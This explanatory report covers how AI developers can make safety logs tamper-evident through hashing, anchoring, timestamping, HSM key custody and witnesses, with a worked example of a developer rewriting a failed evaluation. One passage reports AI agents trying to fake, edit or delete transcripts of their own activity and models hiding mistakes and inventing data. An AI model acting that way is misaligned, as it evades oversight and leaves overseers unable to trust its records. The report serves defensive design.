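# Key custody, external witnesses and trusted timestamping for AI developers' safety logs

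## Signed logs, and why the key holder can rewrite them

Key custody, external witnessing and trusted timestamping are ways of stopping an organisation from secretly altering its own records. Each gives another party part of the record-keeping: a share of the secret key that signs the records, the clock that dates them, or a copy of a short fingerprint that any later version must match. Stockbrokers, software publishers and the companies that issue website certificates already use arrangements like these. For AI developers, meaning the companies that train the most capable AI models (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among them), the most important records are those about safety.

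Before releasing a model, a developer's staff test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and record the scores. They compare the scores with a threshold the company set in advance, above which it has promised stronger safeguards. The developer then documents its decision on whether to release the model, with an executive's sign-off, and writes an incident report if the model later does harm. Each of these documents or data files is a *safety record*. A *log* is an ordered list of safety records, or of their fingerprints, to which staff should only ever add.

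Hardly anyone outside the company reads these records until something has gone wrong and a court, a regulator or an insurer wants to know what the company knew on the day of release. By then the records may be years old, and the company may have a strong reason to want them changed. Older regulated fields face the same problem. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) discusses AI in clinical trials, medicine and finance, where regulators want an audit trail that they can still inspect months or years after the event.

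A later reader needs to know whether the file the company hands over today is the same one its staff wrote at the time. Whether the test was any good or the staff were honest is a separate question, and there are other ways to falsify a log than changing an old entry. Cryptography has good tools for detecting changes to a file, but they have one major weakness, which is that whoever holds the signing key can rewrite the log.

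### Hashes, signatures and chains

The tools come from research on secure logging. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) described a way to protect the entries a computer wrote before an attacker captured it. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) gave definitions and proofs for such schemes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) developed the tree-based proofs that most public logs now use in some form.

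A *hash* is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file. The widely used hash function SHA-256 returns 256 bits for a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives one that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work back from a hash to the file. So anyone who has kept a file's hash can later check whether the file has changed, even if they have not seen it in the meantime.

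Even if nobody can work backwards from a hash to the record, an attacker may be able to guess the record by hashing candidates until one matches. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* gives this as the reason for not using plain hashes of users' email addresses in a public directory of encryption keys. A safety record can be far easier to guess than an email address. If the form is standard and the only unknown is "over the threshold" or "not over", there are two candidates. To prevent guessing, the writer can use a *salted hash*, which means joining a secret random value, the salt, to the record before hashing it. In an example from OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *selective disclosure mechanics*, an attacker learns from an unsalted hash that somebody is 25, but cannot do so once the hash includes a random 128-bit salt. The salt doesn't help the developer swap the record, because that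 would require finding a second pair of salt and record with the same hash. If the salt is lost, though, nobody can match the record to its hash.

A *digital signature* ties a file to a key. The signer has a secret number, the signing key, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check only that the holder of the signing key signed that exact file. Mih (2026) points out in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, a draft internet standard, that a signed record does not show when its producer made it, or whether a neighbouring record has since disappeared. If producers sign each record and put the results in ordinary storage, Mih writes, the log's integrity "rests entirely on the operator's word".

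A *hash chain* can expose missing entries. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so the last hash depends on every earlier entry. If someone changes, removes or reorders entries in the middle, the links after that point stop matching. The chain alone can't expose a change to the last entry, because nothing comes after it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a logging system for AI agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) by editing entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone exposed nine of the edits and missed the one to the last entry. Signing the last hash closes that gap and protects the whole chain.

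### Trees, checkpoints and proofs

Checking a chain means going through every link, which is awkward for a long log. Crosby and Wallach report that, in a log of 80 million events, proving that one randomly chosen event is present might take 800 megabytes of data with a classic chain but took 3 kilobytes with their tree.

The tree in question is a *Merkle tree*, a tree of hashes. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until a single value is left, the *root*. For four entries it looks like this:

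```
         k            root
       /   \
      g     h
     / \   / \
    a   b c   d       hashes of the entries
    1   2 3   4       entries
```

Here g is the hash of a and b together, h is the hash of c and d, and k is the hash of g and h. Changing entry 2 changes b, which changes g, which changes k. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the specification for public logs of website certificates, also requires the log to put a 0 byte in front of an entry before hashing it and a 1 byte in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

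A *checkpoint* is a short signed statement of the log's size and root at one moment. (In a plain hash chain, the last hash serves as the root.) A checkpoint fixes every entry in the log without revealing any of them, so a developer can give one to an outsider and disclose nothing confidential except the number of entries. The *tlog checkpoint* specification, which sets out a common format, forbids a log from signing a checkpoint inconsistent with one it signed earlier. The operator has to follow this rule voluntarily, because whoever holds the signing key can still use it to sign an inconsistent checkpoint.

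An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is under a particular root. For entry 2 above, the developer supplies the record plus a and h. The reader hashes the record to get b, combines a and b into g, combines g and h into k, and compares k with the root in the checkpoint. The proof needs two extra hashes for a log of four entries and about twenty for a log of a million.

A *consistency proof* shows that a longer log begins with exactly the same entries as a shorter one. Suppose the log grows from four entries to seven. The new tree has the old root k on its left and, on its right, a hash l that covers entries 5 to 7. The proof is l. A reader who hashes her saved copy of k together with l should get the new root. The proof needs more hashes when the old size is not a power of two. Laurie and colleagues give the maximum as the base-2 logarithm of the log's size, rounded up, plus one, which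 is 21 hashes for a million entries.

### The March evaluation

Take a developer whose log for one model holds four entries. The log computes each entry's hash from the entry's position, the previous hash and the record:

hash of entry *i* = H(*i* ‖ hash of entry *i* − 1 ‖ record *i*)

where H is the hash function, ‖ means joining end to end, and a row of zeros stands in for the hash before entry 1. The hashes in this table are invented, and cut to four characters for legibility. A real log would salt the records too.

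| Entry | Record | Hash at the end of May | Hash after June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (February) | Test plan, with the danger threshold | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 2 (March) | Evaluation result: model **over** the threshold (after June: **not over**) | c27e | 81d4 |
| 3 (April) | Release approved | 5b06 | e93f |
| 4 (May) | Review: no incidents since release | a4d1 | 07bc |

At the end of May the developer signs a checkpoint: four entries, last hash a4d1.

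An engineer who has access to the storage but not the signing key might want to remove the March result. If he edits only record 2, anyone who recomputes the chain gets 81d4 where the log has c27e, and the check fails at entry 2. If he also recomputes every later hash, the chain is consistent again and ends in 07bc. But the signature covers a4d1 and he cannot make a new one, so the signature check fails.

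Testing a hash chain only against changes made without recomputing it can make the chain seem more secure than it is. Nakrani (2026) tested *AuditWeave*, a software library that keeps hash-chained records of AI-assisted work, in 2,000 random trials. In each trial a program edited, reordered, deleted or inserted an event, and verification caught all 2,000 changes. None of those trials can have included a full recomputation of the chain afterwards, since the recomputed chain would have passed. Nakrani acknowledges that the library does not by itself defend against somebody who controls the storage and recomputes everything. Adding a signature narrows the group who can do this undetected from everybody with access to the storage to everybody with access to the key.

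In June the model turns out to have helped somebody carry out a cyberattack, and journalists ask what the developer knew. Now the tamperer is the developer itself, or whichever manager there can use the key:

1. The developer replaces "over" with "not over" in record 2. Entry 1 stays as it is.
2. It hashes the new record 2 together with the old hash of entry 1, and gets 81d4.
3. It recomputes entry 3 (same record, new previous hash) and gets e93f, then entry 4, and gets 07bc.
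4. It signs a new checkpoint with the genuine key: four entries, last hash 07bc. If the checkpoint has a date in it, somebody types in the end of May.
5. It deletes the old record, the old hashes and the old checkpoint.

A regulator who receives this log three years later will find no trace of the change. Every hash she recomputes will match, and the signature will be valid under the developer's public key, because the altered account of March is an intact chain signed with the developer's key. A longer log would not have prevented this, since building a chain of 100,000 events takes about four seconds on Nakrani's timings.

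Replacing the chain with a Merkle tree doesn't prevent this. The developer can recompute b, g and k, sign the new root, and give a correct inclusion proof for every entry, including the false one. It can also replace an earlier month's checkpoint and give a correct consistency proof that the present log extends the replacement. Mih points out that a producer with two conflicting histories can pass the consistency check on each separately. Bindschaedler and colleagues found the same in tests where they started a second version of a log from each of ten points in the original. Checking the second version by itself exposed none of the ten forks, whether the log used the chain alone or added trees. Comparing it with roots they had earlier placed on a public blockchain exposed all ten.

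### What an old checkpoint catches

Suppose an auditor still has the original checkpoint she received at the end of May, four entries ending in a4d1, but has none of the records.

If she asks for the log in June, she catches the change without opening any records. The new checkpoint also has four entries, but it ends in a different hash, 07bc. The same four entries cannot produce two different last hashes.

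If she comes back in September, when the log holds seven entries, she cannot compare the two checkpoints directly because they cover logs of different sizes. With a chain, she would have to recompute the first four links and check the result for entry 4. With a tree, she asks for a consistency proof *from her own May checkpoint* to the September one. The developer sends l, the hash that covers entries 5 to 7, and she combines it with her k from May. The developer computed its September root from the altered k, so her result does not match it and the proof fails. In the procedure that Laurie and colleagues give, the failure appears at the last step, where the reader compares the values she has rebuilt with the two roots she started from.

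If the developer sends a false l, that value would have to combine with her k to produce the September root, and finding one that does would mean breaking the hash function. The developer would also fail against an April checkpoint, from when the log had three entries. The proof then includes g, which covers entries 1 and 2, and the reader uses it to rebuild both the old root and the new one. If the developer sends the original g, the new root comes out wrong, and if it sends the altered g, the old root does. The developer can refuse to send any proof, but a developer with an honest log could easily produce one.

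The result depends on where the earlier checkpoint came from. If the auditor had accepted a "May checkpoint" from the developer in September, along with the rest of the files, every comparison would have passed.

Her checkpoint shows that something in the first four entries changed, but not which entry or what the original contained. She could prove what the March entry was only if somebody had kept the original record 2, its salt, and its inclusion proof (the hashes a and h) to check against the May checkpoint. Even without these, she can show two checkpoints that contradict each other, both valid under the developer's public key, and anyone can confirm the contradiction. The developer's remaining defence would be that somebody stole the key.

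Hashing and signing expose tampering by people who do not have the signing key, but they establish nothing about the key holder's conduct. The formal results have the same limit. Kao proves that a hash-and-sign scheme detects tampering by an adversary who has the public key and can request signatures on any events it likes. The adversary succeeds if it then produces valid evidence for an event it never asked about. Its chance of success is no greater than a small multiple of the chance of breaking the hash function plus the chance of forging a signature, which is zero for practical purposes. But the proof assumes that the adversary does not have the signing key, which would let it produce such evidence immediately.

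Kao also proves a property called non-equivocation, which means that an adversary cannot produce two different sequences of entries with the same final hash. This property does not give the regulator what it wanted, because it does not rule out two sequences with different final hashes, such as the a4d1 and 07bc sequences the developer produced in June. It guarantees the auditor that no rewritten log will match her a4d1, but it does not help a reader who has never seen that hash.

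The early designers of signed logs did not expect signatures alone to stop a key holder from rewriting entries. Schneier and Kelsey assumed that the logging machine reported to a second, trusted machine, and said that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker has taken control. Their scheme also has the logging machine destroy each key after use, to limit what the key holder can do later. In a 2006 mailing-list exchange preserved in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey said that such logs work only if the machine is honest when it writes them. Crosby and Wallach started from a harder case, much closer to the developer's, in which nobody trusts the party that builds and signs the log. Their design catches tampering by that party only if somebody outside keeps collecting its signed commitments and asking for proofs that they are consistent with each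 other, and they assume that at least one of these auditors is incorruptible.

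## What it means to move trust away from the developer

In June the developer rewrote its log without anybody's help. If an auditor had kept the May checkpoint, the developer would have needed her to replace her copy with the new one or get rid of it. Moving trust away from the developer means keeping records in such a way that lying about them requires either help from someone outside the company or a break-in to that outsider's systems.

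The first step is usually *anchoring*, which means placing the log's current hash with an outsider. The *anchoring interval* is the time between writing an entry and the first anchor that covers it. How much anchoring helps depends on which of six kinds of cheating is involved.

| Act | How long the developer can do it alone | Whose help it needs after that | What outsiders can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
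| Changing an old entry | Until the next anchor | Everyone who holds a hash covering the entry | Expose it |
| Backdating a new entry | For dates since the last anchor | Whoever dates the anchors | Expose it |
| Showing a split view | Until readers compare checkpoints | Any outsider both readers rely on for the comparison | Expose it |
| Leaving an entry out | Indefinitely | Nobody | Nothing, unless they already expect the entry |
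| Destroying or withholding the log | Indefinitely | Nobody, unless an outsider has full copies | Expose it with a hash, prevent the loss with a copy |
| Writing a false entry at the start | Indefinitely | Nobody, unless an outsider watched the test | Nothing, with a hash or a date alone |

Backdating a record in a log is hard. Suppose nobody reviewed the risks before the April release, and in June a manager writes a review and dates it to March. She can't insert it between entries 2 and 3 without changing every later hash. She can add it as entry 5, but the auditor's checkpoint shows that the log had only four entries at the end of May. If she instead presents it as a separate file with a March timestamp, she needs a timestamping authority (a service that signs a hash together with the time it received it) to sign a false time.

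In a *split view*, the developer shows one log to the auditor and a different one to the regulator. Each log passes every check when examined alone. Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors share the checkpoints they collect with one another, or that the developer publish them where everyone sees the same ones.

Hashing doesn't help with a record that never reached the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals. The system can show that a whole batch of events is missing, but not that a single event went unrecorded. An outsider would notice the gap only if she had another reason to expect the record, such as a contractor's invoice for running the test. The developer can also withhold a result, release the model, and log the result later as if it were new. A timestamp doesn't catch this. Haber and Stornetta (1991) point out in *How to Time-Stamp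 a Digital Document* that a timestamp is evidence only that nobody has backdated the document, and its contents may be much older.

Deleting the last few entries of a log can go unnoticed. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI-designed genetic sequences, notes that the beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain, so a shortened log looks like one that never had the missing entries. To detect the deletion, a verifier needs the last hash and the number of entries from another source, and even then she learns only that something is missing. Schneier and Kelsey say that cryptography cannot prevent deletion, and that preventing it requires write-once storage or a paper printout.

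These measures cannot detect the sixth act, which is entering a false result. If an engineer falsely types "not over" in March, every later hash, signature and date will still be correct. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* states, "Lies can also be recorded in logs." Only someone who saw the test or can repeat it can contradict the entry.

Most of the table's last column is about exposure, which requires somebody to look. The same transparency.dev article compares a log to a shop's security cameras. A guard watching the screens can stop a thief at the door, but if nobody watches until the stock count comes up short, the footage is useful only for working out what happened. Likewise, a safety log that a regulator opens three years after an incident can only help explain it.

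### A bad result on day 3

Schneier and Kelsey described the anchoring interval as a "knob" that the designer sets according to how often she expects somebody to take over the machine.

Suppose a developer anchors its safety log only on the last day of a 91-day quarter. On day 3, an engineer logs a test result showing the model over the danger threshold. No outsider holds a hash covering that entry until day 91, so for 88 days the developer can change "over" to "not over" without leaving a trace. The anchor will then protect the false version just as well as it would have protected the true one. Anchoring every hour would shorten this window to an hour at most.

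Those 88 days give the developer hindsight. It may release the model on day 40, and by day 91 it knows whether anybody has been hurt and whether journalists are asking questions. It can keep the honest record if all went well and change it if not. With hourly anchors, anyone who wants the result changed has to decide before the next anchor on day 3, without knowing whether the result will ever matter.

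Companies have used hindsight in this way with stock options. An option lets an executive buy shares later at a price fixed on the day of the grant, so it is worth more if the share price was low that day. Some firms looked back over recent weeks and picked a grant date when the price was low. Until August 2002, most grants had to be reported to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) by the tenth day of the following month. The deadline then became two business days.

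Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, estimated the share of manipulated grants by comparing each company's share returns in the 20 trading days before and after a grant. With honest dates, the return after the grant should be lower than the return before it about half the time. If it is lower for only 38.5% of grants, the estimated share of manipulated grants is 1 − 2 × 0.385, or 23%. For unscheduled grants priced at the day's market price, which were the most tempting to manipulate, the estimate was 23% before the new reporting deadline and 10.0% afterwards. For all grants reported within one day, it was 0.3%.

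The new deadline may not explain the whole fall in manipulation, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which introduced it, also tightened much else in corporate reporting. But *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* (2006) found that the suspicious price pattern tended to grow with the reporting delay, which suggests that the delay itself matters. Grants filed after the deadline had a manipulation rate of 19.9%, close to the old level, against 7.0% for those filed on time. Part of that gap must come from backdating causing late filing, since a firm that picks a date three weeks back is bound to file late. But the gap still suggests that a short deadline does little if nobody enforces it.

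Cost is not much of an obstacle to anchoring at short intervals. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the cost of placing a hash on a public blockchain. At the fees they assumed, one anchor costs less than a quarter of a cent on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, so hourly anchors for a year would cost about $20. On Ethereum itself, they would cost about $60,000.

Two gaps remain even with hourly anchoring. Anchoring can't protect a result before someone logs it, so a result that sits in an engineer's inbox until day 60 is unprotected until then. The developer can also skip anchors, and Bindschaedler and colleagues note that an outsider has to watch for irregular ones. Sending a checkpoint every hour, even when the log hasn't grown, makes a missing one stand out.

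### The employee, the company and the AI agent

So far "the developer" has stood for whoever does the cheating, but it matters a good deal who that is.

A single employee, or an intruder with an employee's stolen password, may try to alter a log that the rest of the staff want intact. This has happened in auditing, where firms must keep their working papers for inspectors. Accounting Today's *PCAOB sanctions partner for altering workpapers* reports that Heber Maughan, an audit partner, created, changed and backdated papers, then gave them to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of audit firms, without disclosing what he had done. A hash held by another department can work as well against one person as a hash held by a regulator, provided that person can't reach it.

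When the whole company is acting together, keys, clocks and copies protect a log only if they are outside the company's control. Auditor Liability Bulletin's *PCAOB Sanctions Firm and Three Partners for Attempting to Deceive Inspection Staff* (2024) describes a New York accounting firm whose staff learned that inspectors were coming, backdated their sign-offs and changed the clocks on their computers. A second department or an internal time server would not have stopped them.

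As with the intruder, the company usually wants to catch an AI agent working with staff credentials. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an investigation of a 2026 incident at OpenAI in which agents tried to fake, edit or delete the transcripts of their own activity. An internal anchor can expose this if the agents have no access to it. But an hour gives an agent ample time to tamper, since it can edit a file in milliseconds. Requiring approval from two staff accounts also offers little protection if agents are operating both.

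An agent that runs the tests can write a false first entry too. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. A company caught with an altered log can also now blame an agent. The company itself therefore has one more reason to keep the anchors out of its agents' reach.

### Whom the reader trusts instead

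A reader who relies on an outsider to catch the developer has to trust that outsider. Haber and Stornetta recognized early that a timestamping service could collude with a client to put a false date on a document. They proposed including details of the previous client's request in every certificate, so that a false stamp would not fit into the sequence. They thought the only way left to cheat was to invent a chain of stamps long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

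Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* shows how a client and a dishonest timestamping service can backdate a document without any other accomplices. They attach the false stamp directly after an old, genuine one, and then attach later genuine stamps to the false one. A challenger who checks forwards from the false stamp finds nothing wrong. Checking backwards should expose the fraud, because the owner of the old stamp would name a different client as the next one. But if the cheating client had submitted a meaningless document at that point, the owner would name him. The reader of a log therefore still has to trust the service.

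A *trust assumption* states which parties must be honest, and must have kept their keys safe, for a claim to hold. transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* recommends setting out each claim, who makes it and who believes it. For the March result, the claim might be "this file existed by 14 March". With only the developer's signature, the reader assumes that nobody with access to the developer's key has lied. With a timestamp, she assumes that the timestamping authority stamps the correct time and has kept its key safe. If she requires timestamps from two unrelated authorities, she will accept a false date only if both fail.

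Bindschaedler and colleagues make a similar comparison, in which using a public blockchain requires assuming that the chain keeps running. The advantage of a blockchain is that two parties in a dispute need not have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. Although they built a blockchain system themselves, they concede that a timestamping authority or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on one.

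The reader may have to trust each outsider only for a narrow claim. A timestamping authority sees only a hash and vouches only for a time. A witness checks that a new checkpoint extends the last one before signing it, and vouches only for that check. A regulator who reads a record before signing it vouches for more, and so can be wrong about more. The reader benefits most when the outsider has little to gain by lying. An authority with thousands of other customers would risk its whole business by lying about one developer's result, whereas a small firm that depends on the developer's fees might be more willing to lie.

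### Do companies really rewrite their records?

Key custody, external witnesses and trusted timestamping would be a lot of trouble for little benefit if companies seldom falsify old entries, and there is a good case that they mislead people mostly in other ways. A developer that wants to look safe can run a test five times and log only the best run, or skip the test.

The nearest evidence about AI developers comes from public rankings of model quality, which are very different from safety tests but involve many of the same companies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and found that the site let a few favoured companies test several versions in private and publish only the score of the one they chose. In its simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 before one release,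 according to *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), which adds that a public auditor sees one score and none of the others. Companies could publish selectively in this way without altering any records. Hiring outside testers doesn't necessarily prevent selective reporting. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed the safety policies of 12 developers and found that none committed to letting outsiders write their reports independently and without suppression.

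People do rewrite records, though, particularly when they expect an inspection. The PCAOB issued an alert in 2016 about auditors altering files in connection with its inspections, and its *Enforcement Spotlight* on the practice counts 33 disciplinary orders for failing to cooperate with inspections. Nobody knows how many altered files the inspectors missed, so it is hard to say how rare rewriting is.

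The better reply to the objection is that a fixed record also makes it riskier to lie about the past. Suppose the developer logs the March result honestly, because in March it is routine paperwork. In June it tells journalists that its tests showed no danger, and a court orders it to produce entry 2. Without the anchor, nobody could disprove the developer's denial. But if an auditor holds the May checkpoint, the court can check whatever record the developer hands over. The true record would contradict the developer's statement, and a false one wouldn't match the checkpoint. If the developer hands over nothing, it has to explain what happened to an entry that is known to have existed.

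Anchoring can also expose some omissions if the developer logs its plan before testing starts. If entry 1 lists twelve tests and only eleven results follow, a reader will ask about the twelfth. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting AI evaluations in which evaluators describe how they deal with the "file-drawer" risk, meaning tests that nobody reports. It mentions hashes of unpublished plans as one kind of check. Such a plan would have revealed Meta's 27 versions only if Meta had been required to name every version tested.

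The weakness of this reply is that staff who can't amend an entry later may write less and settle awkward questions by phone. A rule against releasing a model without a logged result for every planned test would limit this, but someone other than the developer would have to enforce it.

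## Hardware security modules and the custody of signing keys

The developer needed its signing key to rewrite its log in June. If the key is an ordinary file on a server, an intruder can quickly copy it and sign false checkpoints from another machine for years. Organisations with an important key therefore usually keep it in a *hardware security module* (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs data without releasing the key.

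### What an HSM does

When a member of staff tells a hardware security module (HSM) to create a key, it uses its own random number generator to create a signing key and the matching public key, and outputs only the public key. Nobody can read the signing key out of the HSM afterwards, although many HSMs can export an encrypted copy to a second HSM as a backup if the owner has chosen that setting. When the log needs a new checkpoint, the logging software sends the HSM the checkpoint's hash and receives a signature. The HSM signs only for callers the owner has authorised, who must identify themselves with a password, a certificate or a smartcard. Breaking open the casing doesn't help a thief much. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an article from the Asia-Pacific registry of internet addresses, describes how the HSMs that hold the master key of the internet's domain name system can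 destroy the key automatically when they detect tampering.

Many HSMs can use *key attestation* to give an outside auditor evidence that the developer's key is held in the device and not also in a file. The manufacturer installs its own key in each device at the factory, and the device uses that key to sign a statement that the developer's key was generated in the device and has settings that forbid export. The auditor checks the statement against the manufacturer's public key, so for this claim she relies on the manufacturer and not on the developer. The statement doesn't identify who may use the key, and a second device may hold the same key if the settings allow encrypted backups.

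How hard an HSM is to break into depends on the model. FIPS 140-3, the current US government standard for cryptographic equipment and software, has four security levels. Level 1 requires sound cryptography but almost no physical protection. Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show when somebody has opened the device. Level 3 requires the device to detect the opening and erase its keys, and each operator to log in individually. Level 4 extends the detection to the whole casing and adds protection against attacks that make the device malfunction, such as exposing it to abnormal voltages or temperatures.

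NIST, the US standards institute, scheduled the remaining certificates for FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, to move to a "Historical List" on 21 September 2026, and Encryption Consulting's *FIPS 140-3* confirms that they did. Buyers who need validated equipment for a new system should now look for a 140-3 certificate. AMP Inc.'s *FIPS 140-2 Expiration Date* points out that the change does not automatically make existing installations unusable. It also does not make a device any easier to break into. The levels mostly rate how well a device protects its key from attackers, and even a level 4 HSM does not prevent its owner from signing a false checkpoint.

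### Stealing a key and using it

Someone who has copied a signing key can sign anything on their own computer, and the owner has no record of it. Keeping the key in an HSM is safer because someone with access to the device must send it each request and can no longer sign once the owner revokes that access. Until then, their signatures are as valid as any others. The device receives only a 32-byte hash, so it cannot check whether the log has been falsified.

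In June the developer is the owner, and its managers decide who is on the list of callers. They can submit the altered checkpoint ending in 07bc exactly as they submitted the one ending in a4d1, so the HSM doesn't stop the rewrite. It does weaken the developer's excuse if an auditor produces two contradictory checkpoints. A developer with its key in a file can say that somebody stole the key. A developer with an attested key that nobody can export has to say that somebody used its device without permission, a narrower claim that investigators can look into.

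DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the signed certificates by which web browsers recognise genuine websites, kept its signing keys in HSMs in a physically secure room, but an intruder still obtained fraudulent certificates in 2011. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports the security firm Fox-IT's findings about the break-in. The intruder entered the company's network through outdated web servers on 17 June, reached the servers that sent requests to the HSMs on 1 July, and obtained the first fraudulent certificate on 10 July. By 20 July there were at least 531. Attackers used one of them, for Google's sites, to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran.

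Fox-IT found no sign that the intruder had taken a key out of an HSM. DigiNotar's staff activated each key by putting a smartcard into the device. Some keys were evidently active all the time, because the servers were automatically signing lists of cancelled certificates, which requires an active key. Anyone who controlled such a server could get signatures without removing the key. Fox-IT ruled out misuse only for the keys used for card payments in shops, because DigiNotar reported that their smartcard had been in a vault for the whole period.

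DigiNotar also couldn't reconstruct what the HSMs had signed. It had no record of when staff had activated the keys. The certificate servers kept their logs on their own disks, where the intruder had tampered with them. The HSMs kept logs too, but deleted them whenever they were switched off, and DigiNotar hadn't followed the manufacturer's recommendation to send them to a separate machine. Of the 531 fraudulent certificates named in the surviving logs, Fox-IT could recover only 333.

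The break-in matters most for safety logs because it cast doubt on genuine older certificates. The software may have allowed the intruder to issue certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones, including dates before the break-in. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected services, whatever its date. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. If an AI developer's HSM signed unrecorded requests for ten days, years of genuine checkpoints would likewise be open to doubt unless an outside party had kept copies or dated them independently.

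### Who can make the device sign

If the HSM's owner is the problem, the obvious remedy is to have someone else own it. How much this helps depends on who can make the HSM sign after it has moved.

| Who holds the HSM | Who can cause a signature | Can the developer get a rewritten log signed by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its managers and staff, or an intruder using their access | Yes |
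| A cloud provider | The same people, through the developer's account | Yes, though the provider may have a record of the request |
| An outside custodian | The custodian's staff, normally at the developer's request | Only if the custodian signs without checking |
| A regulator | The regulator's staff | No, if the regulator checks what it signs |

Renting an HSM from a cloud provider does not put the signing key in outside custody, because the provider guards the device against thieves but signs whatever its customer submits. The provider does keep a list of signing requests with its own times on them, which DigiNotar lacked. A regulator could compare this list with the developer's log and ask, for example, why the device signed a checkpoint in June that is dated May. This check works only if the developer can't delete the list from its account settings.

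An outside custodian, such as a firm that the developer pays to hold the key, can do more if its contract requires it. A custodian that signs every request with the right password protects the log no better than a cloud provider would. If it instead keeps the last checkpoint and requires a consistency proof before signing the next one, the June rewrite fails. However, the custodian could sign a false log without the developer's involvement, or go out of business while holding the key.

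If a regulator holds the signing key, the developer can't take its business elsewhere. But the regulator can then forge the developer's records, and it may one day be the developer's opponent in court. A developer's signature on a log entry is useful evidence because only the developer could have made it, so the developer can't later disown the entry. If the regulator's staff made the signature, the developer can say that they wrote the entry. A log that needs a checkpoint every hour would also stop whenever the regulator's system did.

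For these reasons it seems better for the developer to keep its own key and for an outsider, acting as a witness, to add a second signature with a different key. The developer's signature shows whose log it is, and the outsider's shows that somebody else has seen it. The remaining problem is limiting what the developer can do with its own device.

### Limits on the caller

One limit on rewriting the log is a counter inside the HSM that nobody can set back. The device adds the next number to everything it signs. Suppose the developer signs one checkpoint a month, so that February's is number 1 and May's is number 4. If the developer changes the March entry in June, it must replace the checkpoints for March, April and May, and the new ones are numbered 5, 6 and 7. A regulator who reads the log three years later sees 1, 5, 6 and 7 and asks for the missing 2, 3 and 4.

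The counter also exposes a more careful fraud, in which the developer signs two versions of the log in May, one with "over" and one with "not over", and decides later which to keep. Discarding either version leaves a gap in the numbering. This check works only if the regulator insists on seeing the signed record for every number and doesn't accept the explanation that number 4 was a test or a failed request. The counter also shows only the order of signatures, not their dates. And a backup HSM with the same key might have its own counter, so the developer could produce a second number 4.

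A device can also reject the false checkpoint outright if it stores the size and root of the last checkpoint it signed. The developer sends the new size, the new root and a consistency proof, and the device signs only if the proof is valid. At the end of May the device has stored "four entries, root k". If the developer submits four entries with a different root in June, the device returns an error. If the developer waits until the log has seven entries and submits a root computed from the altered record, it can't supply a valid proof, just as it couldn't for the auditor who had kept the May checkpoint. The developer can't get two versions signed in May either, because the device rejects the second.

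An ordinary HSM can't do this if it receives only a hash, so the developer needs one that can run added software inside its casing. An auditor then has to know which software the device is running, that the developer can't replace it without erasing the key, and that nobody can restore the device's memory to an earlier state. As with anchoring, the rule protects an entry only once the device has signed a checkpoint covering it.

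Forward-secure signing works by destroying keys, as Schneier and Kelsey's logging machine did. In the simplest version with public keys, the developer creates twelve key pairs in January, one for each month, and publishes all twelve public keys. Checkpoints in March get a signature from the March key, and at the end of the month the developer erases it. Other versions keep one public key for the whole year and compute each month's signing key from the last with a function that nobody can run backwards:

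signing key for month *t* + 1 = F(signing key for month *t*)

Either way, an intruder who breaks in during June finds the June key and can work out or steal the later ones, but cannot forge a May checkpoint. The same is true of a manager who does not think of altering the March result until June.

Erasing old signing keys does not protect against a developer that planned ahead. Whoever sets up the system holds the January key and can copy it to a memory stick before the log has any entries. From that copy, they can compute every key through December, including those the official system has since erased. If the system uses twelve separate keys instead, they can copy all twelve. The log, its public keys and its signatures look the same whether or not someone kept a copy, so an auditor who arrives in June cannot tell from them, or from the original keys, whether a copy exists.

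Creating the signing keys inside a hardware security module (HSM) that blocks export would prevent copying, if somebody checks the settings. The device also has to erase each key on time, which it can't do reliably if the developer sets its clock. The export block, the erasure schedule and control of the clock all depend on how the device is set up, so it makes sense to have outsiders present when that happens.

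### A witnessed key ceremony

A *key ceremony* is a meeting at which people follow a written script to create or use an important key in front of witnesses. The best-documented one protects the domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into network addresses. Signatures let a computer check that the addresses are genuine, and they all depend on a single *key signing key* (KSK) for the top level, or root. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates domain names, holds the KSK through its IANA department. The KSK signs only the list of valid keys. Verisign, a company, maintains the root's contents and signs them with its own keys.

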